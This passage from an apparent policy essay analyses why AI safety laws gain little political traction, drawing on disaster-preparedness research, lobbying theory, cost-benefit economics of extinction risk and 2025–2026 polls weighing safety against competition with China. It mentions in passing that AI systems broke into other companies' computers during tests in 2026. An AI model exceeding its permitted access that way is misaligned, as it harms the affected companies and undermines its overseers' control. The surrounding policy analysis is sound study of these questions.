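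These findings conflict less with Healy and Malhotra's than they seem to. In the survey, the researchers told respondents exactly what the governor had spent and why. In a real election, few people know how much their government has spent on flood defences, but people do know whether they received a cheque. Voters can therefore approve of preparedness and still not reward it. Gilens and colleagues suspect that politicians do little to publicise what they spend because they believe voters are uninterested, and that this keeps voters uninformed.

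Nicholas Short, one of the paper's co-authors, has told officials who expect voters to punish them for spending on preparedness, "you are wrong". Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) reports his conditions, which are that the spending is not wasteful, both parties support it, and officials explain what losses it would avoid.

The same gap between approval and reward exists for AI. Most adults support independent safety standards but few vote on the issue, so a politician can know that people support a safety law and still see no advantage in passing one. Congressional staff who expected AI to matter little to voters in 2026 had therefore judged public opinion correctly, unlike the legislators in Anderson and colleagues' survey.

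### Pandemic preparedness before and after Covid

A pandemic is a closer comparison with an AI catastrophe than a flood is, because it can kill people everywhere at once and one country's precautions may not be enough. The United States did plan for one, according to Glock (2022), a policy researcher at the Cicero Institute. The White House issued a national strategy for pandemic influenza and a plan for carrying it out, with updates in 2009 and 2017. The United States also made a plan with Canada and Mexico, and the World Health Organization began requiring its members to have their own plans.

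Plans cost much less than laboratories and trained staff. While officials were updating their plans, Congress let the main federal grant that helps state and local health departments prepare for emergencies fall from about $940 million a year in the early 2000s to $675 million by 2020, before adjusting for inflation.

Covid was about as large a warning as any country could receive about the danger of pandemics. Congress approved roughly $4.6 trillion in relief and other emergency spending in 2020 and 2021. In September 2021 the White House proposed a plan to prepare for the next pandemic that would cost about $65 billion over seven to ten years, around 1.4% of that sum, and Congress never funded it in full. Much of the relief replaced incomes that people had lost when businesses closed, and by then it was too late for preparedness to remove that need. The comparison still suggests that governments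 fund relief after a disaster much more readily than preparation for the next one.

Voters still supported preparedness. In the survey by Gilens and colleagues, majorities of even the most sceptical groups, including Republicans and people who distrusted experts, said the government should have spent more to prepare for a pandemic like Covid. When the researchers repeated some of their questions in 2023, support for spending more on preparedness had fallen by 6.6 points on a 100-point scale and support for relief by 3.0. People still strongly preferred to put preparedness first, and they supported it about as much for public health disasters as for natural disasters.

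This fits the incentive explanation, because legislators neglected something their constituents told pollsters they wanted. But the parties also fought bitterly over Covid, and the sceptical groups were less enthusiastic about pandemic spending of any kind. Congress might have refused the money for that reason even if voters normally rewarded preparedness.

### Business influence when few people are watching

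Organised groups usually care about an issue even when voters don't, so politicians are seldom free to do as they like. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that business usually gets its way on issues that the public ignores. When an issue is technical and obscure, reporters don't cover it and politicians gain nothing by mastering it, so politicians depend on the expertise of companies' permanent staff. Once the public starts paying attention, politicians can win votes by opposing business, and lobbying loses much of its power.

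Culpepper's main example was the rules on hostile takeovers, in which one company buys another against its managers' wishes. Managers could largely shape these rules because few voters cared about them. Executive pay was different, because voters understood it and were angry about it.

Rules for advanced AI models resemble takeover rules. They depend on thresholds for computing power, definitions of a serious incident and deadlines for reporting one. They burden only a few large companies, each with a strong reason to fight them, while the benefits are spread so widely that hardly anyone would campaign for them. The disclosure laws in California and New York lost their more demanding provisions while industry was lobbying against them. But the industry lost almost every local vote on data centres, which people can see and complain about.

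Culpepper's argument fits both outcomes but doesn't easily explain Illinois, where legislators approved compulsory AI audits that the industry had opposed elsewhere, even though few voters followed the debate. The argument also can't establish that lobbying caused the losses in California and New York, because a governor who sincerely found the original bills too burdensome would have removed many of the same provisions.

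Once the public has made up its mind, the industry's explanations may not change it. According to Mills, the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan told focus groups that data centres support services such as satellite navigation and Netflix. Some participants replied that those services already seemed to work well, and asked why anyone needed more data centres.

### AI money in the 2026 elections

The AI industry used campaign money as well as quiet lobbying. Leading the Future, a network of political groups, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million in promised backing from prominent Silicon Valley investors and Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI. Mills reported that its affiliated groups supported candidates from both parties, hoping to influence how politicians would treat AI. Nick Penniman, who founded the political reform group Issue One, expected AI leaders to "play both sides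 of the aisle as much as possible" so that any regulation would be weak.

Companies that favoured stricter rules paid for campaigns too. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. That was a fifth of the amount Leading the Future had announced at its launch.

The industry's campaign spending gained it little in the November elections. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026), an analysis by the publication Transformer, concluded that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly and groups favouring safety had done well. It also judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, although any federal law would still need President Trump's signature.

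Public concern about AI is a poor explanation for this result. Transformer's analysis found little sign that AI had decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures, which agrees with Buchanan's polling. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, and a wave of that size would defeat many candidates regardless of who paid for their advertisements. The safety groups may have backed more of the candidates who were going to win anyway.

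The results are also an imperfect test of Culpepper's argument, which concerns expertise and access more than campaign advertising. A campaign group works in public, and its spending can give voters a reason to distrust a candidate. It may also have influence before anyone votes. A state legislator who hears that a $100 million fund is looking for candidates to oppose might quietly drop a bill, and that decision would not show up in election results.

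### How long a shock keeps people's attention

Anyone who argues that low salience protects business also has to explain how salience rises. For disasters, the usual explanation is a focusing event such as Hurricane Katrina, and Healy and Malhotra describe Katrina's effects far from the places it hit.

In January 2005, seven months before Katrina, California's water department warned of a flood crisis in the Central Valley, where the levees were inadequate. Large-scale action came only after the hurricane. In 2006, 64% of voters approved Proposition 1E, which allowed the state to borrow $4.1 billion for flood control. Supporters had cited Katrina in their ballot argument. In Los Angeles County, 67% voted for it, even though most of the money would be spent elsewhere. Congress also reorganised FEMA that year and provided $3.6 billion for levees and other flood defences.

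Attention then faded, even in New Orleans. In late 2006, 30% of the city's residents named repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of its voters named hurricane protection as their top priority. The real decline was smaller than it looks, because the first survey counted two priorities per person and the second only one, but the difference in questions probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

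Preparation had also faltered after earlier hurricanes. After Hurricane Betsy struck New Orleans in 1965, the federal government began a large project to improve the levees, which it expected to finish in 1978. It later postponed completion to 1991 and then to 2008, so the work was incomplete when Katrina arrived. After Hurricane Andrew, President Bill Clinton reorganised FEMA, but preparedness lapsed again during the years without a major storm.

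Most disasters don't become focusing events. Across all the counties in Healy and Malhotra's data, relief spending rose after damage but preparedness spending did not. Bechtel and Mannino found that exposure to a disaster doesn't raise support for preparedness. Together, these findings suggest that a disaster has to dominate the national news to change policy, and that personal experience of one isn't enough.

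The September 11 attacks had a more lasting effect. The government invested heavily in preventing further attacks on passenger jets, and Healy and Malhotra think it may have spent too much. Airport security is unusual among precautions because travellers see it every time they fly, whereas people who benefit from a levee may never look at it.

The AI break-ins of 2026 were a much smaller shock than Katrina or September 11, and if public attention fades as it did in New Orleans, politicians may have only a year or two to act on them. Laws and permanent offices would survive that loss of attention better than voluntary promises, because they stay in place until someone acts to remove them. But the levee project after Hurricane Betsy had both a law and a budget and still ran decades late.

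A focusing event can also change minds for reasons unrelated to elections. A legislator who supports stricter AI rules after a break-in may be reacting to news coverage, or may have learned that AI systems are harder to control than they had thought. Healy and Malhotra could call neglecting preparedness a mistake because floods happen often enough to estimate what a dollar of protection saves. Nobody has comparable records for an AI catastrophe. A politician who votes against an AI safety law could be responding to the same incentives as one who neglects a levee, or could sincerely doubt that the law is worth its cost.

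## The view that uncertain AI risks deserve less weight than known economic costs

Lawmakers often turn down protection against doubtful dangers, and they would waste a great deal of public money if they didn't. A legislator who votes against an AI safety law may have concluded that the evidence of a coming catastrophe is weak and that the cost of the law is real. If so, catastrophic AI risk would carry little political weight because legislators had judged it sensibly, not because they lacked imagination or nerve.

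The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made the fullest case for this view, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, but over decades, because companies and institutions are slow to reorganise around a new technology.

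### Probabilities that nobody can check

Narayanan and Kapoor point out that forecasters estimating the risk of human extinction from AI have to rely on their own judgement, because they have neither a record of similar events nor a reliable theory. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car accident from the records of similar drivers, and astronomers can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid strike from physics and thousands of small impacts.

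Those judgements differ widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people skilled at predicting events such as elections, estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. Participants tried to persuade each other and could earn money for succeeding, but few changed their minds.

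A forecaster's past record can't show whether their estimates of very unlikely disasters are accurate either. Suppose one forecaster always gives the correct probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that, under a common scoring method, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to tell confidently which was better. Someone who greatly overestimates the chance of very unlikely disasters could therefore have an excellent reputation. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that estimates of AI risk are too high, partly because people who already worry about AI are more likely to take up forecasting its risks.

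Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of such numbers, since reasonable people can reject them. They compare an AI catastrophe to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. Further measurements resolved the question. Research might likewise show that the risk of AI escaping human control is zero, and that possibility would be a reason to fund the research before imposing restrictions.

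One weakness of the comparison is that astronomers had seven years to take more measurements. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that by the time anyone has concrete evidence of an AI catastrophe, it may be too late to act. A reader also objected in a comment on the 2024 essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their claim that restricting AI is unnecessary or would make things worse.

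### Rules that could guard against the wrong danger

A legislator may agree that AI is dangerous without knowing how. If the danger is a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans, it makes sense to let only a few developers build the most powerful models and to watch them closely. If the danger is people using AI for cyberattacks, terrorism or surveillance, Narayanan and Kapoor think this policy could backfire. A flaw in one of the few models in use would expose everyone who relied on it, and defenders would have less access to the tools they need.

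Some proponents of this view prefer what they call resilience, which means making society better able to prevent and withstand harm whatever its source. For example, software companies can use AI to find and fix their own security flaws, and laboratories that make DNA to order can screen requests for dangerous sequences.

This argument is a reason to oppose licences for AI developers, but not every safety law. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend transparency requirements, incident reporting and whistleblower protections because these would be useful whichever danger turns out to be real. Those are the main elements of California's SB 53. Their reasoning does not justify removing whistleblower protections from the RAISE Act, as New York negotiators did.

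In May 2026 they returned to the subject in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They acknowledged that their argument about slow change doesn't apply to misuse, since an attacker can use a new model without waiting for organisations to adopt it. They expected schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk. They still opposed heavy restrictions, because freely available models were only months behind the best ones. Banning the release of a dangerous model would therefore give defenders a few months, and a government that wanted more time would need increasingly intrusive controls.

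### The costs of being careful

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) criticized the strongest form of the precautionary principle, which requires governments to regulate an activity even when nobody can show that it is likely to cause significant harm. He argued that the principle gives no guidance because regulation creates risks too, so it forbids both regulating and doing nothing. For example, a regulator who holds back a new medicine for further testing protects patients from its side effects, but other patients may die waiting for it.

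Encryption shows how precaution can go wrong. In the 1990s the US government tried to restrict software that scrambles messages, fearing that criminals would use it to hide from the police. As Narayanan and Kapoor recount, courts and officials eventually undid those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Stricter rules would have prevented some crimes, but nobody could have measured their cost at the time.

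Some scholars think precaution is right when the probabilities are unknown. They favour a rule called maximin, which is to choose the policy whose worst possible outcome is least bad. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, uses this rule to defend early regulation of AI. Since human extinction is about as bad as an outcome can be, maximin would favour a policy that eliminates that possibility almost regardless of its cost.

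In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein describes three situations in which maximin is a poor guide. Removing the worst case may impose large costs, give up enormous benefits, or create new risks whose size is also unknown. A strict limit on AI could do all three, for example by slowing medical research or letting another country take the lead in AI.

In the economic model in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026), a regulator decides whether a developer can release an AI system at once or must test it in a controlled setting. After a test, the regulator uses the results to approve or withdraw the system. The results can settle some of the disagreement about the risk, but this approach assumes that testing is safe, and the AI systems that broke into other companies' computers in 2026 did so during tests.

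### Falling behind as a security risk

In September 2026 President Trump told the United Nations that whoever wins at AI wins outright. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, quotes the remark as a blunt statement of the idea of an AI race. The competitiveness argument is usually about jobs and investment, but this version is about safety. A rival government with much better AI might be able to break into American power stations or defence systems. And if AI could cause a catastrophe, a rule in one country might only ensure that somebody less careful built the dangerous system first.

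An example with made-up numbers shows when the risk of losing the lead to a rival country would be a good reason to reject a safety rule. Suppose American companies have an 80% chance of building the first dangerously powerful AI, and a rival country has a 20% chance. The risk of extinction is 1% if the Americans are first and 2% if the rival is, so the overall risk is 1.2%. Now suppose an American safety rule halves the risk from American systems. If it doesn't affect who is first, the overall risk falls to 0.8%. The rule would increase the risk of extinction only if it slowed American companies enough to raise the rival's chance of being first from 20% to more than about 47%.

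A modest disclosure rule would hardly have such a large effect, but a long ban might. The example also leaves out the military danger of falling behind, which could justify rejecting a rule with a smaller effect. Anyone using the argument therefore needs to estimate how much a particular rule would slow the country down.

The argument is also hard to reconcile with doubt about catastrophic AI risk. If AI will be so powerful that the country with the best system dominates the world, the worry about losing control of that system does not seem far-fetched. A legislator who dismisses extinction as speculative should be just as sceptical that the best AI system would bring world dominance.

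Narayanan and Kapoor are consistent on this point because they doubt both claims. They compare AI accidents to accidents at nuclear power stations, which mostly hurt the country that allowed them. Countries didn't race to build unsafe power stations the way they raced to build nuclear weapons. The comparison doesn't cover military AI or cyberattacks on other countries, where the case for worrying about a rival is strongest. It also wouldn't apply to a loss of control over AI that harmed every country.

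### What economists say about small chances of disaster

Economists typically answer the claim that a danger is too uncertain to matter by multiplying the size of the loss by its probability. A large enough loss can justify action even when it is unlikely.

Writing about climate change in 2009, the economist Martin Weitzman argued that ignorance can strengthen the case for precaution, because people who have seen little evidence can't rule out extreme outcomes. If each tenfold increase in damage makes a disaster only five times less likely, each step up in size adds twice as much to the expected loss as the step before, and the worst cases dominate. Under Weitzman's assumptions, there was no limit to what society should pay to avoid them. Another economist, William Nordhaus, replied that this result holds only under special conditions. Another problem is that similar reasoning could justify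 unlimited spending on any disaster that nobody can rule out.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) avoids unlimited sums by putting a finite value on each life. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million when deciding whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At that rate, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to the average person, which is more than annual US gross domestic product (GDP) per person. Jones compares this with the Covid pandemic, when the United States faced a mortality risk of about 0.3% and gave up nearly 4% of its GDP.

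Jones's main estimate assumes a 1% risk of extinction over the next ten years, half of which spending could remove. He also assumes that spending a year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. This calculation counts only people alive today. When Jones ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP, but in a third of them it was zero. Spending nothing was best when the risk was very low or when money did little to reduce it.

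The forecasting tournament's estimates show how strongly the spending level in Jones's equation depends on the probability of the risk. If the AI experts' 3% is spread evenly over the years to 2100, it comes to about 0.4% per decade. At that risk, with Jones's other assumptions unchanged, the equation gives spending of about 6% of GDP a year. The superforecasters' 0.38% comes to about 0.05% per decade, and the equation then gives zero. A legislator who trusts the superforecasters could therefore accept Jones's economics and still vote against spending anything. But the risk may not be spread evenly. If the superforecasters expected most of it within a few years, they would have a reason to spend now.

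Others reach conclusions similar to Jones's. Growiec and Prettner, in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), find that even a risk of about 1% would justify giving up at least 10% of consumption every year, assuming that this would remove the danger. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more spending on preventing catastrophes, without giving any special weight to future generations. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that work like Jones's assumes an AI with the wrong goals would harm people, without analyzing what the AI would gain by it.

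Economic growth is also worth something, and Jones asked how much risk it could justify in an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). He imagines an AI that raises growth to 10% a year but carries a constant annual chance of killing everyone. People should keep using it as long as

annual growth ≥ annual risk of extinction × value of a year of life,

where the value of a year of life is measured in years of average consumption. For the average American today it is about 6. With a 1% risk, the right-hand side is 6%, so the AI is worth using. As people get richer, they lose more by dying, and they should stop when a year of life is worth 10 years of consumption.

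How long people should use the AI depends on how much they enjoy extra money once they are rich. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to their wellbeing, they should use it for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If wellbeing instead has a ceiling, as many economists assume, they should stop after about four and a half years, with a 4% chance of extinction. At a risk of 2% a year, they should never start. Jones calls the 1% and 2% figures "completely made up". He also finds that people should accept much larger risks if AI would help them live longer, because it would then save lives as well as raise incomes.

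### A worked example of a safety rule

Suppose a safety rule lowers annual growth by 0.1 percentage points for ten years in a $30 trillion economy that would otherwise stay the same size. The economy would be 0.1% smaller in the first year, a loss of $30 billion, and 1% smaller in the tenth, a loss of $300 billion. The losses over the ten years would total $1.65 trillion.

Suppose also that extinction would kill 330 million Americans, with each life valued at $10 million, and that deaths elsewhere are not counted. The total loss would be $3,300 trillion. The rule's $1.65 trillion cost is 0.05 percent of that, so the rule is worth its cost if it lowers the chance of extinction by at least 0.05 percentage points, or 1 in 2,000.

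That answer leaves out the future after year ten, counts a death in fifty years the same as one today, and assumes the rule works. The table relaxes these assumptions. Where it uses discounting, future money and lives count for 3% less with each year of delay.

| Assumptions | Cost of the rule | Cut in extinction risk needed |
|---|---|---|
| As above | $1.65 trillion | 1 in 2,000 |
| Discounting, with extinction in year 20 | $1.35 trillion | 1 in 1,360 |
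| Discounting, with extinction in year 50 | $1.35 trillion | 1 in 560 |
| Discounting, extinction in year 20, economy stays 1% smaller for good | $8.79 trillion | 1 in 210 |
| As in the first row, but the rule has only a 10% chance of working | $1.65 trillion | 1 in 200 |
| Permanent loss as above, and only a 10% chance of working | $8.79 trillion | 1 in 21 |

For rules that might not work, the last column shows how much the rule must reduce the risk if it does work. In the last row, the required cut is 4.8 percentage points, which is more than the median AI expert's entire estimate of the risk of extinction by 2100 (3%). A legislator who held those assumptions would be right to vote against the rule. If the only change is that the rule has a 10% chance of working, the required cut is 0.5 points. That is a sixth of the AI experts' estimate, but more than the superforecasters' entire estimate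 of 0.38%.

Other changes to the calculation favour the rule. Counting the other eight billion people on Earth, or future generations, would greatly raise the estimated loss from extinction. The rule might also prevent smaller disasters. Above all, 0.1 points of growth is a high estimate of the cost of a law like SB 53, which applies only to a few very rich companies and mostly requires them to publish documents. If the rule cost a hundredth as much, about $16.5 billion, it would need to cut the risk by only 1 in 200,000 to be worthwhile, or 1 in 20,000 if it had a 10% chance of working. This kind of calculation can justify opposing expensive rules with doubtful benefits, but rarely cheap ones.

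### Forecasters have underestimated AI progress

In their 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor said that anyone who had to choose should trust the superforecasters over the AI experts, because specialists tend to forecast worse than trained forecasters. But in the 2022 tournament, both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters were further off. In 2025, for example, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top school students, well before either group's median forecast.

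This weakens the main reason for preferring the superforecasters' low estimate of extinction risk. It doesn't show that the AI experts' estimate is right, since someone can predict the speed of progress well and still misjudge whether the result will be dangerous.

Narayanan and Kapoor's view doesn't depend on slow technical progress. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and society to change more slowly. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, would threaten their view. They have tested whether AI agents can carry out open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. Stronger models have come out since then, and the team plans to repeat the tests regularly to get early warning if the results change.

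### Telling careful weighing from bias

A careful sceptic and a biased one may cast the same vote, but one difference between them is whether they can say in advance what would change their mind. Narayanan did so in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), where he described his framework as correct unless and until a break such as recursive self-improvement occurs. Few legislators have been as specific. Governor Newsom vetoed a kill switch in 2024 and proposed one in 2026. This looks like a response to evidence, but the subject had also become more popular with politicians by then.

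The economic costs in this debate are less well known than they sound. Claims that a law will drive companies out of a state or give China the lead are also forecasts, often without numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that nobody can reliably measure the benefits lost when a policy limits access to AI. A legislator who demands proof of the danger but accepts a lobbyist's prediction about jobs is holding the two claims to different standards.

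A legislator who opposes a safety law because it is expensive should become more favourable as it gets cheaper. Several did when California and New York passed narrower laws after rejecting or rewriting broader ones. Legislators who say they prefer resilience to restrictions should also be willing to fund it. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that the federal government has done little, even on measures such as transparency and auditing that both sides of the debate support. Congress did similarly little on pandemic preparedness.

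Reasonable doubt about AI risks explains lawmakers' choices better than those of many voters. Doubt about probability can't explain why Germans rated the end of humanity about as bad as AI in hiring, or why a quarter of American voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two issues. Some of those voters may have doubted that any politician could prevent it.

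## What people choose when safety and competitiveness conflict

When pollsters have asked Americans to choose between AI safety and staying ahead of China, the results have ranged from an even split to 80% against 9% in favour of safety. A voter who weighs the risks carefully could decide that staying ahead matters more than reducing a small chance of catastrophe, and politicians who oppose AI rules often speak as if most voters had decided this.

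### The polls side by side

Two polls in 2026 tested whether people would accept falling behind for the sake of AI safety, and the results differed. In an April survey by the polling firm Change Research, a majority wanted stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead (Swartz, 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). In a September survey by the London firm Public First for the news outlet Politico, most respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind to reduce that risk (Goddard, 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*).

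Other pollsters set safety against speed or innovation without telling people that the country might lose its lead by putting safety first. Change Research's *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation* reports one such question from 2025. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports another, which Gallup asked that year. Fox News asked two, covered in *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) and *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) covers the pace of development. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a survey that asked only how much an American lead matters, without presenting a trade-off.

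| Poll | When and whom | Question or choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change Research, reported by Swartz | April 2026; 2,702 registered voters | Stricter AI rules, even if China might take the lead | Majority for stricter rules |
| Politico Poll, reported by Goddard | September 2026; 2,064 adults | Whether it is acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind to reduce the risk to humanity | Split |
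| Change Research | March 2025; 2,299 registered voters | "strict rules to make AI safe and fair, even if it slows innovation", or fewer rules to promote innovation and competitiveness | 62% to 20% for strict rules |
| Gallup, reported by Vigers and Lall | 2025; adults | Keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development is slower, or develop as quickly as possible with fewer rules | 80% to 9% for keeping rules |
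| Fox News, reported by Balara | December 2025; 1,001 registered voters | A careful approach to manage risks, or rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% for care |
| Fox News, reported by Balara | May 2026; 1,002 registered voters | Protect the public interest, or promote innovation | 80% to 19% for protection |
| CBS News | September 2026; Americans | The pace of AI development | Slow it, but do not stop it |
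| Quinnipiac University Poll | September 2026; adults | Which of four options AI companies should follow | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated; 47% slow down |
| Pew Research Center | June 2026; 3,488 adults | How important it is for the US to be the world leader in developing AI | 43% extremely or very; 34% somewhat; 22% not too or not at all |

Polls that ask only about leadership can make it seem that the public puts the AI race first. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) concluded that Americans share the White House's view of AI as a race the country must win. In its survey of 2,000 adults, 72% rated American leadership at 6 or more on a scale from 0 to 10, and the same share rated their concern about a Chinese lead that high. Pew's 43% looks much lower, but it rises to 77% when people who answered "somewhat important" are included.

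People can want their country to lead in AI and still put safety first. In Gallup's poll, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, and 80% wanted to keep safety rules even if development slowed. At least 59% of adults held both views, since the two shares add up to 159%. A question about the lead alone can't show which one people would give up if the two conflicted.

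### A choice between proposals in seven countries

Researchers can also learn what people value by having them choose between packages whose features vary at random. They call this a conjoint experiment. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran one in December 2025 with 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each about the workplace, policing and warfare. Before each set of three, they read a short text on the benefits and risks of AI in that field. One pair looked like this:

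| Feature | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose: to strengthen | people's safety against AI harms | technological innovation in AI |
| Who would develop the regulation | government authorities | technology firms |
| Where it would apply | national level | international level |

People picked the proposal they preferred and rated both on a seven-point scale. Someone who chose Proposal 1 in this pair might have cared about safety or just distrusted technology firms. But across thousands of pairs, safety proposals came from governments as often as from firms, and applied nationally as often as internationally. If people still chose safety proposals more often than innovation proposals, the proposals' purpose must be the reason.

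When people had to pick one proposal from each pair, safety proposals won about 56% of the time and innovation proposals about 44%. That 12-point gap was about four times the gap between government and firms, or between international and national rules.

Those figures slightly understate the preference, because in about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same purpose. When the purposes differed, people must have chosen safety about 60% of the time (0.43 × 50% + 0.57 × 60.5% ≈ 56%).

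A 60 to 40 lead is clear, but much narrower than Gallup's 80 to 9. Careless answers explain some of the difference, since they pull any result towards 50-50. About 39% of participants failed an attention check, and 56% of choices went to whichever proposal came first. But preferences were only slightly stronger among the people who passed the check.

The wording of the alternatives probably matters more. Gallup's respondents could choose fast development only by accepting fewer rules for safety and data security. In the conjoint experiment, a proposal to strengthen innovation was itself a form of regulation, and supporting it did not mean accepting more danger. On average, people rated even the less popular kinds of proposal above the middle of the scale.

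The preference for safety was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States, even though the United States has the most obvious lead to lose. It was somewhat weaker in Brazil and South Africa, and modest in India. People in China also leaned toward safety, but the result fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.072, meaning a difference at least this large would appear about 7% of the time if people had no preference). Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India may put more weight on growth because their countries are at an earlier stage of economic development.

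People preferred safety about as strongly for warfare as for policing and the workplace. This is surprising, because falling behind a rival is most dangerous in war, and the introductory text had mentioned battlefield advantage. But none of the proposals named a rival, mentioned catastrophe, or stated that safety would leave the country weaker, and "AI harms" could mean anything from unfair dismissal to human extinction. The experiment therefore shows what people want regulation to aim for, but not how much they would give up for it.

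Highly educated people with high incomes and managerial or professional jobs also preferred safety to innovation, but less strongly than everyone else. Most legislators and lobbyists belong to this group, so the competitiveness argument may seem stronger to lawmakers than to their voters. Lundgren and Tallberg did not plan this comparison before collecting their data, so it is weaker evidence than their main results.

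### Why the answers differ so much

Some of the variation comes from the alternative offered. In AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters, 63% chose a temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's over no regulation at all. Only 21% chose a ban when the alternative was mandatory safety standards. Support for an identically worded ban on local data centres fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative changed from data centres with no AI rules to data centres with AI rules. So most people who pick a strict policy in a forced choice may be rejecting the other option. The same may be true of people who choose safety rules over developing AI as fast as possible.

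Mentioning China can also change people's opinions. The clearest evidence comes from America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project that asked Americans the same question before and after raising the threat of the Chinese Communist Party leading the world in AI.

| Preferred policy | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Limit rapid AI development in the US | 66% | 50% |
| Develop AI as quickly as possible | 19% | 33% |

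Support for limits fell 16 points, and its lead over support for rapid development shrank from 47 points to 17, a big change for a few minutes of questions. But people who answer the same question twice, with a warning in between, may guess what the pollster wants to hear, and the survey had no comparison group that answered twice without the warning. The survey is also undated, so its figures may come from a period when fewer people worried about AI.

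In the Fox News polls, about 80% of voters chose the cautious option whether or not the question mentioned China. These results don't settle whether naming China makes a difference. The December question presented staying ahead of China as a reason for speed but didn't tell voters that a careful approach would lose the race, so they could choose care and still hope to win.

Mentioning China did seem to change which voters were most cautious. In December, when the question mentioned China, voters under 30 were more likely than those over 65 to want a careful approach. In May, when it did not, 88% of voters aged 65 and over put protecting the public first, compared with 66% of those under 30. Older voters may have responded more to the mention of China because more of them value American leadership in AI. Pew found that 56% of people aged 65 and over called it extremely or very important, compared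 with 26% of those aged 18 to 29. This is only a plausible reading, because the age groups in each Fox poll were small and the questions differed in other ways too.

People also disagree about whether the United States has a lead to lose. In Pew's survey, 36% of adults thought China was already more advanced in AI, 12% thought the United States was, and a third weren't sure. Someone who believes China is ahead may see little loss in "ceding" a lead they don't think the United States has, which could have raised support for stricter rules in the Change Research survey. The same belief might make other voters more anxious to catch up.

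In the Politico Poll, support for caution depended on what people would have to give up. The Express Tribune reported that 48% wanted to pause AI development to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted to continue because advanced AI could bring significant benefits. That 17-point lead disappeared when caution meant falling behind. The wording about the danger can't explain the split, because the question mentioned the gravest possible risk. More likely, many people didn't think the risk was high. Although 63% saw a real possibility of destruction, 26% called the risk moderate and only 37% called it significant or almost certain.

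The two surveys also differed in what people had to accept. Change Research asked in April about stricter rules, and a company can follow many rules without losing much time. Politico asked about slowing down, which by definition means losing time. Events between the two surveys don't explain the drop well, because the AI break-ins disclosed from July onwards should have made people more willing to give something up for safety.

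### Who paid for the poll

Organisations that commission polls often have a position on AI, and this can affect the wording. TIME reported in 2024 that 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred a "careful controlled approach" to being the first country with extremely powerful AI. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for caution, ran the poll and described the careful approach as preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States. A voter worried about China could therefore choose caution for national security reasons.

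Groups on other sides of the debate also have interests. America's New Majority Project published its results with advice on how to use them, noting that the Chinese threat "can soften support for restrictions on AI development". Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, covered a poll commissioned by the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of actors, musicians, writers and others whose work AI threatens. In that poll, more Americans supported AI guardrails and copyright protection than agreed that leading China was important.

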